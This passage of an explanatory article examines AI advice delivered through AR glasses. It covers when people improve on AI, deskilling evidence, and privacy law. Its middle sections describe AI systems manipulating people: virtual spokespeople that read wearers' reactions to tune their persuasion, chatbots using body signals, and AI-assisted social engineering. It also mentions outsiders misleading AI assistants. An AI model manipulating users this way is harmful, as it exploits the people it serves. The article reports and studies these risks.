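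The person also doesn't have to check everything. Suppose an AI is right 99 per cent of the time overall and can flag the 2 per cent of cases where it is right only 60 per cent of the time. The limit for those cases is about 23 per cent, and they contain four-fifths of its mistakes. A technician who sees only the flagged cases can therefore add something even to a very good AI. This depends on the AI being able to identify the cases it is more likely to get wrong, and the doctors' trial gives no reason to assume that it can.

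### The pace of progress

The limit gets tighter as the AI improves, so the speed of improvement matters. METR measures the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A later correction cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 the longest was at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that length.

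Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models did the rating. In an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

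Neither measure gives a value for *p*. An AI that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time is right much less often than the AI in the 90 per cent example, and leading a project doesn't guarantee a correct result. A person may be very useful on long tasks but add nothing to short ones that the AI almost always gets right.

There seems to be no comparable series for assisted people. The closest evidence is the two meta-analyses, which found that AI raised human performance by 0.64 and then 0.53 standard deviations. They covered different tasks and people, so the lower second figure doesn't mean AI has become less helpful. A proper series would test the same kinds of people on the same kinds of tasks every year, using the best available AI, and compare their results with those of the AI alone. Without one, no direct measurement supports the claim that people with AI glasses will improve as fast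 as machines.

Vaccaro and colleagues may have built part of the solution, a new meta-analysis that updates itself. AI agents do most of the work, searching for papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. A second AI agreed with 83 per cent of a sample of decisions about which papers to include, and the researchers checked small samples themselves.

### What the person may have that the AI lacks

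Most of these experiments gave the person and the AI the same information. At work, the person often knows more. A technician may have cleaned the strainer that morning without recording it, and can confidently reject the AI's advice to check it again. *ComplLLM* (2026) notes that researchers are developing methods for cases where people know something about the context that the AI doesn't. But the technician could also just tell the AI about the cleaning. The pair would then do better than the AI alone because the technician supplied information, not because the technician overrode the AI's decision.

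Goals are harder to hand over to an AI. Suppose a hospital's pump is wearing out, and someone has to choose between stopping it now and risking a breakdown at the weekend. An AI might estimate the chance of a breakdown better than anyone on site, but the hospital still has to decide how much risk to accept. In most experiments, the researchers have already made that kind of choice by defining the right answer, so the scores don't measure what people contribute by making it.

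A person may also have to take legal responsibility. If the law requires a qualified engineer to approve a repair, the AI can't do the whole job alone, however accurate it is. The useful comparison is then between engineers with and without AI, and there is good evidence that AI helps them. Whether the engineer also improves the repair still depends on the override rates discussed earlier.

Physical work gives people their clearest advantage, since a technician still has to clear the leaves from the strainer. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, so their average misses some of the most useful partnerships. But being able to do the repair doesn't make the technician better at diagnosis. If the AI is much better at diagnosis, the best arrangement may be for it to choose the repair and for the technician to carry it out. Dividing work this way did relatively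 well in the newer meta-analysis, though it falls short of what Licklider meant by a partnership.

### From screens to glasses

Nearly all this evidence comes from people at ordinary screens. The override calculation applies equally to glasses because it doesn't depend on how the advice arrives, and there is no obvious reason why wearing a display would make the weaker partner a better judge. But glasses could change how often people override the AI and how often they are right to do so.

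The doctors in the skin trial had one to two minutes per question and could read extracts from the AI's sources. A technician on a ladder who sees "Low inlet pressure: check strainer" has less time and no sources, and will probably catch fewer mistakes. But the technician can open the strainer and look, while nobody told the doctors whether their answers were right. After a few months, a technician might learn which kinds of advice to doubt.

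Researchers could test this by adding another group of technicians to a trial with faulty pumps. This group would wear the glasses but have to carry out every instruction unless it was unsafe, while the other group would be free to disagree. In both groups, people would do the physical work with help from the same AI, so any difference in results would come from the wearers' judgement.

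## What relying on the device does to skill and judgement

Being free to disagree with the glasses only helps technicians who can tell when the glasses are wrong, and daily use might weaken that ability. Relying on the device can do harm in three ways. Technicians may accept wrong advice while wearing the glasses, may get worse at diagnosing pumps without them, or may be unable to work when the glasses fail or the maker withdraws them. These problems can occur separately. A skilled technician can follow a wrong instruction on the first day, before losing any skill. Someone who never learned to diagnose a pump has no skill to lose, but still can't do the job when the battery runs out.

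Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, as when someone writes a shopping list. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, distinguish it from cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. A technician who asks the glasses for the normal inlet pressure and then works out the fault is offloading. One who reads "check strainer" and reaches for a spanner may be surrendering, but an onlooker couldn't be sure, because a technician who had thought it through would do the same.

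### Accepting wrong advice

Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by controlling when an assistant gave wrong answers. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, and registered their predictions beforehand. Each person answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. The best-known question of this kind asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Participants could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short, confident explanation in both cases.

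In the first experiment, people without the assistant got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. People who had it got 71.0 per cent right when it was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They opened it on just over half the questions. After opening it, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent when it was wrong.

The last figure sounds worse than it is, because people would often have given the same wrong answer without the advice. They got 54.2 per cent of the questions wrong without the assistant and 68.5 per cent wrong with bad advice available, which is about 14 more mistakes per 100 questions. Shaw and Nave also count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, although a person can check an answer carefully and still be fooled.

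The assistant also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persists when the advice is wrong and people earn money for being accurate. A technician who would once have admitted not knowing and called a colleague may now go ahead with the wrong repair.

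In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds to answer each question. Without help, their accuracy fell from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Under the time limit, those who used the assistant at least twice got 71.3 per cent right when it was correct, which was better than unaided people did without the limit. When it was wrong, they got only 12.1 per cent right.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20.0 per cent for participants who got neither pay nor feedback, and they followed good advice slightly more often. They still followed wrong advice more than half the time. Because the experiment combined pay with feedback, it can't show which of them helped. A technician who opens the strainer and finds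 it clean gets that kind of feedback from the work itself.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and across the three experiments, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow it. These results come from single sessions with one kind of puzzle and an older model, GPT-4o. The mistakes were also ones that Shaw and Nave knew people would find tempting. Stranger mistakes might be easier to catch, at least for someone who knows the subject.

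### When access pays on average

These results give a simple estimate of how good an assistant has to be before access to it helps. If it is right on a share *q* of the questions, people break even when

71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*) = 45.8

which gives *q* = 0.36. Access therefore helps on average once the assistant is right on about 36 per cent of questions. The same calculation works for the third experiment:

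| Condition | No AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

Pay and feedback raise the break-even point because they make people much better on their own, so bad advice hurts their performance more. The unaided figures for the third experiment are less certain because they come from one question per person. A current model would easily pass all of these thresholds on similar puzzles.

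People can beat their own unaided scores and still do worse than the AI alone, though. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong corrected it 19.7 per cent of the time, and in the first experiment they rejected 7.3 per cent of its right answers. At these rates, by the earlier formula for overriding advice, people do better than the AI alone only if it is right less than about 73 per cent of the time.

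The break-even figure also assumes that people treat wrong advice the same way however rare it is. Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time, which gave people plenty of chances to become suspicious. If an assistant is wrong once in 100 diagnoses, a technician who makes five diagnoses a day would get wrong advice about once a month, and a month is long enough to get out of the habit of checking.

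The AI also needs to be right more often when the mistakes it causes are more harmful than those it prevents. In the first experiment, right advice added 25.2 points and wrong advice took away 14.3. With those effects, if each mistake the AI causes is 20 times as harmful as each one it prevents, access to it does more good than harm only when it is right at least 92 per cent of the time. If each is 100 times as harmful, the AI must be right at least 98 per cent of the time.

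Relying on one AI can also lead everyone to make the same mistake at once, a danger that average error rates don't show. Suppose 1,000 plants have the same kind of pump, and each plant's technician independently misdiagnoses 10 per cent of faults. When a new fault turns up everywhere, about 100 plants will get it wrong, and the others can lend them spare pumps. If all the technicians instead follow one AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the average falls to 50 plants per fault. But all 1,000 plants will get the same one fault in 20 wrong, and when that fault occurs, none of them will have a working pump to lend.

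### Losing unaided skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI software overlays marks on suspicious growths in the live video, though on a monitor rather than on glasses. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The centres then switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

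The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The true drop could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

With the AI on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is lower than their unaided rate before they had ever used it. They may have lost skill, with the software only partly making up for the loss. But randomised trials have found that such software raises detection by about eight points, so perhaps the later patients also had fewer adenomas to find.

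The mix of patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, doing nearly twice as many examinations in the later period. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the drop may have come from busier doctors hurrying.

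Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the adjustments probably did not remove all the differences between the patients. She adds that these doctors' overall rate of 25.7 per cent was below the American target of 35 per cent, so the result may not apply to doctors there. The largest fall was at the centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 per cent, and unusually good periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any additional growths they missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

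Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. That would be more a change in attention than a loss of knowledge, and might be quicker to reverse.

Newer studies have been more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. The seven inexperienced doctors detected polyps in 31.9 per cent of examinations before they used AI and 39.5 per cent with it. When they stopped using it, their rate was 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from their original rate. The AI never helped the six experienced doctors much, so they had little reason to depend on it, which makes the study a weak test of whether experts lose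 skill.

A longer Japanese study by Okumura and others followed 53 doctors for three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept getting better at it without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. The doctors were not assigned to AI at random. A letter from two critics, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The critics suggest that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths, much as an arrow on the strainer might keep a technician from noticing a leaking valve. They could be right, but a cancer is usually easier to see than a growth a few millimetres wide, and a difference between the patients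 might also explain the result.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study. There is even less evidence for AI glasses, because the trials with pumps, bolts and windscreens did not test wearers without their instructions after months of use. So the colonoscopy studies are the nearest guide to what years of wearing an overlay might do to skill.

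### Learning a skill with AI

Someone still learning a job may never acquire the skill that an expert risks losing. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this in mathematics lessons. The trial involved nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school over four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the answer, and some without AI. They all then took a test without help.

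KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those working alone, but scored 17 per cent worse on the test. Students with a version that gave hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did as well on the test as those who had practised alone. Bastani and colleagues think the first group used the chatbot as a "crutch".

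The trial covers one school and a few lessons, and it doesn't show how much students would remember a year later. It most clearly shows that practice scores can be badly misleading, since the students who did worst on the test had looked well ahead of those with no AI while they practised. A supervisor who sees only how well an apprentice repairs pumps with the glasses on could likewise overestimate the apprentice's skill. FutureEd counts a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as further evidence that AI lets students skip the effort that leads to learning, but the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

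Visual guidance can also teach. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes a trial in which surgical trainees used a robot to practise stitching a kidney wound on a training model. One group saw the path that an expert's movements would take. In three tests with the guidance off, this group still did better than the other, and in the final test it did better on six important measures. The skill may have stayed because the overlay only shows a movement, which the trainee then has to make, whereas the chatbot in Turkey could do the whole exercise.

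Learners need to be able to work without their device, even if it never fails. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, warns that people who train only with AI may never learn to recognise when it is wrong, though it notes that nobody has yet shown this directly in sonography. The opinion article *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* takes a more hopeful view of AI's effect on doctors, but says that relying on it too much may be especially harmful early in a career.

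The formula for overriding advice shows how this could matter to a technician. Suppose the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, and the technician rejects 2 per cent of its right answers, catches half of its wrong ones, and corrects 70 per cent of those they catch. Together they are right in 91.7 per cent of cases, more often than the AI alone. If the technician's knowledge fades and they catch only a fifth of the wrong answers, the pair is right in 89.6 per cent of cases, slightly less often than the AI alone, even though the AI is as accurate as before.

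### Losing the device

In February 2002, airport security staff in Newfoundland searched Steve Mann and left him without a working wearable computer. He told the New York Times that afterwards he had trouble finding his way, fell at least twice, and boarded his plane in a wheelchair. This is one man's account, and few people have worn a computer for as long as he had.

People who rely on a medical device can lose more. The Argus II gave some blind people a crude form of vision by sending images from a camera on a pair of glasses to an implant in the eye. Its maker, Second Sight, ended production in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. In 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that more than 350 people had the company's implants and could no longer count on repairs or replacements. One woman's implant had stopped working while she was changing trains in the New York subway.

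An owner of ordinary AI glasses can usually replace them, but a cloud failure affects many people at once. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, disrupted apps and websites around the world for much of the day. Glasses that depend on a distant server would stop responding during a similar failure.

Such failures do little harm on average. A technician might get 70 of 100 diagnoses right unaided and 85 with the glasses. If relying on the glasses lowers the unaided score to 60, and the glasses are unavailable 1 per cent of the time, the technician's overall score is 84.75, still far better than 70. Even if they were unavailable 10 per cent of the time, it would be 82.5.

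This calculation assumes that failures come at random, but they may come when the device is needed most. The storm that floods a pump room can also bring down the network. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected just when flying had become difficult. The crew had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Confusing warnings also contributed, so lost skill can't be the whole explanation.

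### What older tools displaced

People have worried about outside aids since at least Plato's *Phaedrus*, in which Socrates tells of a king who objects that writing will make people forgetful. The king may have been right, but few people would give up writing to have a better memory. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in 2011 that people remembered facts less well when they expected a computer to save the information. Dahmani and Bohbot found in 2020 that drivers who had used satellite navigation more had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their way without it. However, they retested only 13 people three years later, so their evidence of decline over time is slight.

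Calculators are a more encouraging case. Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis of 54 studies found that using them in lessons did not hold back students' mathematical skills. But a calculator does one well-defined job and almost never gets it wrong, so users seldom need to catch its mistakes. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Nave says that calculators and satellite navigation took over particular tasks, whereas AI can replace thinking itself. Glasses are an obvious way to make AI easier to reach. Shaw says that people still reach it mostly through phones and computers, and that their reliance on it will grow as those barriers fall.

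Neither man thinks surrender is always a mistake. Someone who can't judge an answer loses nothing by accepting it from a system that is usually right, and may spend the time saved on something they do better. A plant could reasonably let its technicians forget the part numbers of a hundred strainers, but it would be less wise to let them forget what cavitation sounds like, because they need to know that to notice when the glasses have misdiagnosed a fault.

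The case for dependence is strongest for people with impairments. A deaf person who reads captions on glasses isn't neglecting a skill they could have kept up. Brophy, whose article for The Signal is mostly a warning, accepts that memory support could be enormously valuable to someone with cognitive difficulties. He worries more about people who let AI prompt them through conversations, since he thinks people learn to listen and comfort others by practising. For a person who can't manage without the device, the main danger is losing it, as the owners of the Argus II discovered. People in that position need guaranteed repairs and long notice before support ends far more than encouragement to practise without the device.

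### Designs that protect judgement

A pair of glasses could give the technician a hint, such as "compare the inlet pressure with yesterday's", and show the answer only on request. The best evidence for this approach is the Turkish trial, where hints removed nearly all the harm that the ordinary chatbot did to learning. However, the students learned no more than they would have without AI. That may be good enough for an apprentice, who would also repair more pumps with the hints, but an experienced technician dealing with a flooded basement will want the answer right away.

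Reasons given along with an answer help someone who checks them, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as the AI's sources seem to have done in the skin trial by Chanda and colleagues.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that designs which forced people to think before seeing the AI's answer, for instance by asking for their own decision first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, which is a problem for a company that wants them to keep wearing its glasses. Deciding first may also reduce accuracy somewhat, since the doctors in *From Tool to Teammate* gained less from the AI when they gave their own opinion before seeing its diagnosis.

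The most common recommendation is regular practice without the device, and the sonography review calls for training to preserve unaided scanning. The Polish doctors did 47 per cent of their later examinations without AI, far more practice than most employers would allow, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, practice on its own did not prevent it. Practice might need to include feedback. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong advice about twice as often when they received feedback, although they were also being paid. The glasses could provide some feedback by prompting the technician for a diagnosis before showing their own, then recording what was actually in the strainer. This would take a few seconds per job, and after a few hundred pumps the records would also show how often the technician had been right to disagree.

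## Who controls what the wearer sees

Records of when a technician disagreed with the glasses' advice would also show the company that runs the glasses which kinds of advice the technician accepts without checking. Whether this does harm depends on what the company wants, who else can get into the system, and what the law lets them do with the information.

### Why an overlay can influence people more than a screen

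An advertiser who reaches someone through a phone may know what they have searched for and roughly where they are. A company that runs AI glasses could also know that the wearer is standing in front of a shelf of strainers, has picked up the cheapest one, and keeps looking back at another. The camera reveals much of this even without eye tracking, because people tend to turn their heads towards what interests them.

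Glasses can also show an overlay as the wearer reaches for a product, whereas customers have to remember a television advertisement until they get to the shop. Good advice is also most useful when the wearer is choosing what to buy, so designers can't easily remove the opportunity to manipulate people without making the glasses less helpful.

A phone's content stays on its screen, whereas AR can change how the wearer's surroundings look. Rosenberg describes a shop where the aisle with the expensive products looks brighter to one customer only. He also imagines streets where wearers see a construction fence instead of a homeless encampment. It is easier to hide things convincingly with headsets that show video of the room than with see-through lenses, which can add light to a scene but can't easily remove it. But an assistant on any pair of glasses can hide a product by not mentioning it.

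Other people can't see a wearer's overlay. A rival company or a journalist can photograph a misleading poster and complain about it, but may never find out what a pair of glasses showed one customer.

### Virtual products and virtual salespeople

Rosenberg expects advertisers to use AR mainly for virtual product placements and virtual spokespeople. A virtual product placement is a promotional object or experience that a sponsor pays to have blended into the wearer's surroundings. For example, a sports fan might see a passer-by in a team jersey that advertises a bar a few blocks ahead, while other people see something else. A virtual spokesperson is a simulated person or character who promotes something in conversation. In *Privacy Lost*, a 2023 short film that Rosenberg discusses, a husband, wife and son in a restaurant each see a different virtual server, who reads their expressions and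 persuades them to order more.

His most elaborate example takes place in a coffeehouse. A simulated couple appears at the next table while the wearer is looking elsewhere, and starts chatting. Once the glasses detect that the wearer is listening, the couple begins to praise a new car. If the wearer pays more attention when the couple mentions the engine, they talk more about its performance. The wearer takes them for ordinary customers and never speaks to them.

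Human salespeople also study their customers, but Rosenberg thinks the contest with an AI would be much less equal. A customer can learn something from a salesperson's face, whereas an avatar's expression is whatever its operator wants it to be. The platform could also remember which tactics worked on someone and use them again through a character that the person has never met. He proposes several safeguards:

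- Promotional objects should look different from real ones, for instance by glowing or shimmering.
- Virtual spokespeople should look different from human staff, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor.
- Platforms may track location and behaviour to run the service, but should not keep the data.
- The law should limit the use of emotional data, and companies should tell users when they monitor their reactions.
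- AI agents should not use people's reactions to improve their persuasion in real time.
- Avatars should not copy a user's own face, voice or gestures to win their trust.

A regulator could easily check for a glow, but it only marks things that are present. If an assistant recommends three strainers because their makers paid, and leaves out a better one, the glow would not reveal the omission. A ban on keeping data would also rule out the searchable memory that some makers sell, unless the wearer could keep the data under their own control. The ban on adapting to people's reactions goes furthest and would need careful wording, since a good tutor also changes approach when a pupil looks confused.

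### What the persuasion experiments found

Conversational AI can change people's minds. In a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated social and political questions with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic details about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds of the opponent moving towards its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human debater. Without those details, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage.

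In experiments with almost 77,000 people published the same year, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal details made little difference to how persuasive a model was. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and changing the model's instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A company might therefore be able to persuade wearers without using the data the glasses collect about them. But the experiments used profiles compiled in advance, so the finding may not apply to glasses that track how the wearer reacts.

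In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of giving a chatbot data on people's reactions, using a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each of 24 people had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held about a subject such as education or social media. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements and was told to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Participants learned only after the first two conversations that the chatbot could use these signals.

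Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the data and 2.33 when it didn't. After they learned about it, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, which was not statistically significant, though they may just have grown tired of arguing. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the data and 12 of 46 without it. The study was too small to show whether this effect on opinions also shrank after participants learned about the sensing.

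The results don't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions correctly. It always received the data and the instructions to adapt together, so invented heart rates might have worked just as well. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the data (about 68 per cent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92 per cent without the data), and a chatbot that asserts more may just sound more convincing. Testing another group with invented data would help separate these explanations.

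Changing someone's opinion is also easier than changing what they do. Wei and colleagues cite recent studies of charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently affect whether they donated.

People may be able to learn some resistance to persuasive chatbots. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had role-played the training of a language model were less likely to give in to one (odds ratio 0.58). At that ratio, a chatbot that would otherwise persuade half of them would persuade about 37 per cent. The result only just reached statistical significance. In a hotel-choice scenario, the trained participants spent about a third more time with the chatbot and considered it more ethical, so the exercise did not simply put them off using the chatbot.

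No published trial seems to have used AI glasses to steer wearers towards a sponsor's goal. Experiments have shown that chatbots can persuade people, and a small one suggests that body signals may help. The coffeehouse couple, and the idea that such methods would be more effective than any earlier advertising, are still projections. But a voice-only spokesperson needs no new hardware, because the glasses on sale already have speakers.

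In October 2025, Meta announced that from December it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on its services, though not at first in the EU or the UK. This is slower than the process Rosenberg fears, in which a sales pitch changes while the wearer is listening, because the conversations affect only which advertisements appear later.

### Interference by outsiders

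People outside the company may also be able to change what a wearer sees. In a 2023 study by Cheng, Tian, Kohno and Roesner, 21 people did tasks in a mixed-reality headset while misleading content interfered. The interference affected how well they performed, sometimes even after it had stopped, and some of the ways they tried to protect themselves backfired. Other researchers have shown that outsiders can mislead the kind of AI assistant that glasses depend on.

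The Dutch data protection authority examined six models of AI glasses on sale and found security weaknesses that could give outsiders access to recordings or the controls, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*.

Glasses can also help the wearer manipulate somebody else. *On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (2025) describes a study in which 60 people had conversations in simulated social settings with a wearer who was trying to exploit them, both with and without AI help. *PhySE* (2026), a related study, concludes that such help works in face-to-face conversation. It recommends protecting people from unwanted sensing in real time, detecting suspicious patterns of behaviour and building safeguards that users can see.

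Lebeck and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the operating system limit what each app can draw, so that no app could cover a pedestrian or a road sign. An industrial plant can also keep its pressure alarms separate from the glasses, so that a technician still hears about a dangerous fault if someone tampers with the overlay.

### The camera and the people in front of it

Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, argues that AR glasses can't exist without invading people's privacy. In a passage from his podcast quoted by Willison (2026), he says that adding information to what someone sees requires a camera beside their eyes that records continuously. He says no chip that fits in the stem of a pair of glasses is powerful and efficient enough to process those images in real time, so the maker must either send them to the cloud or build something as bulky as Apple's Vision Pro, with a separate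 battery. He concludes that there is an "incredible argument" for not making the product at all.

Patel is largely right about glasses that can recognise and label anything at any moment. Simpler glasses, such as XanderGlasses, can work with less recording, and an assistant can take one picture when the technician asks about the pump. A device that tracks the room to keep an arrow in place could also discard each image almost immediately. Patel's word "recording" covers both a picture that exists for a fraction of a second and one that a company keeps for a year, although the second is a much greater threat to privacy.

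People may also look at the pictures that companies do keep. Swedish newspapers reported that workers at Sama, a contractor in Kenya, reviewed images from Meta's glasses that showed people changing clothes. According to Digital Watch's *EU pressures Meta over alleged smart glasses privacy breaches*, the workers believed people had not agreed to the recordings and said face blurring often failed. A wearer who asks about a plant probably doesn't expect a stranger to look at the picture, and a person in the background has even less reason to expect it.

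A small white light on Meta's glasses is supposed to alert bystanders when the glasses take a photo or video. But *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that in a survey by the German campaign group HateAid, 61 per cent of adults did not recognise the light as a recording signal, and 65 per cent couldn't confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. On newer models, the light also stays off when the camera takes a picture so that the AI can answer a question, according to Biometric Update's *Meta’s smart glasses privacy defense falters when AI can use camera*.

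Face recognition would make each glance more revealing. Help Net Security's *Smart glasses are back, privacy issues included* (2026) reports that two Harvard students have already identified strangers by connecting footage from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to an outside face-recognition system. In June 2026, WIRED found an unreleased feature called NameTag in Meta's companion app, designed to compare faces with a database on the wearer's phone. Meta removed most of it a day later and called it exploratory, according to Biometric Update's *Meta smart glasses patent reignites facial recognition debate*.

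Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, described a feature that would remember a person only when the wearer asked it to. He said the data would be encrypted on the device, with no central database, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta Is Flooding the Market With Smartglasses*. The feature could help someone who struggles to remember faces, and it is far less dangerous than a system that can name anyone in the street. But the wearer would decide for the other person, who may not want a stranger's glasses to remember them.

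Meta's reputation makes its assurances harder to accept. A leaked memo advised releasing face recognition when groups likely to attack it would have their resources "focused on other concerns", according to Computer Weekly's *US lawmakers quiz Meta over ‘dangerous’ facial recognition plans for smart glasses*. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, joined 63 other organisations in a letter opposing the plan.

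### What Meta and Google promise

Google's policies for its new glasses are stricter than Meta's in several respects, according to Biometric Update's *Google’s AI glasses raise questions about enforcing biometric privacy protections*. The companies describe their treatment of pictures taken for the AI as follows:

| | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Faces of bystanders | Removed before upload | Removed on the phone, before Gemini receives the picture |
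| Use after the answer | May use data in protected form to improve products | Deletes pictures at once and doesn't use them for AI training or targeted advertising |
| Face recognition | Not currently used in consumer AI features | Banned, including in other companies' apps |

The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond disputes Meta's first claim. Meta had said that its glasses replace faces with a plain oval or rectangle before any picture reaches its servers, and repeated in court on 26 November that the glasses make bystanders unrecognisable. *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta* (Kulche, 2026) reports that faces arrived perfectly sharp in the association's own tests. The association is suing Meta and so has an interest in the result, but a court-appointed expert could repeat the tests.

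Google's claims also need checking. Its documentation doesn't explain how the system would stop an app with camera permission from identifying a face, particularly an app from outside Google's store. Google's assistant also doesn't have to turn on an outward-facing light when it uses the camera.

Under Meta's policy, ordinary photos, unlike pictures for the AI, stay on the wearer's phone unless the wearer shares them with a cloud or AI service. But according to Help Net Security, terms Meta introduced in April 2025 let it keep voice recordings made after the wake word for up to a year, and wearers who don't want this have to delete the recordings themselves.

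Meta has disabled the cameras on thousands of glasses because people had tampered with the recording light. It said that tampering affected fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses it had sold. Disabling cameras helps against people who cover the light, but it doesn't address pictures for which Meta leaves the light off.

### The law in late 2026

The EU has no law specifically about smart glasses, but its general data protection law, the GDPR, covers much of what they do. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, adopted its first statement on smart glasses on 13 October 2026. According to the board's announcement, republished by Europrivacy (2026), the GDPR doesn't apply to someone who films friends or translates a private conversation for purely personal use, but it does apply to someone who posts the video publicly or wears the glasses for work.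 A technician's employer therefore can't rely on the exemption for personal use.

The companies behind the glasses have their own duties even when the wearer is exempt. According to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) Releases Smart Glasses Statement* (2026), the board expects them to struggle to get valid consent from bystanders, and asking after the recording is too late. A company may instead claim a legitimate interest in using the data. The board thinks this would be particularly hard to justify for AI training, because bystanders wouldn't reasonably expect that use.

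That may change, because EU governments support amendments that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI. Soares reports that their latest compromise drops an unconditional right to object that the European Commission had proposed. These changes would loosen the rules on training, but Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for firmer action on glasses, calling for a coordinated European approach in a paper dated 27 November.

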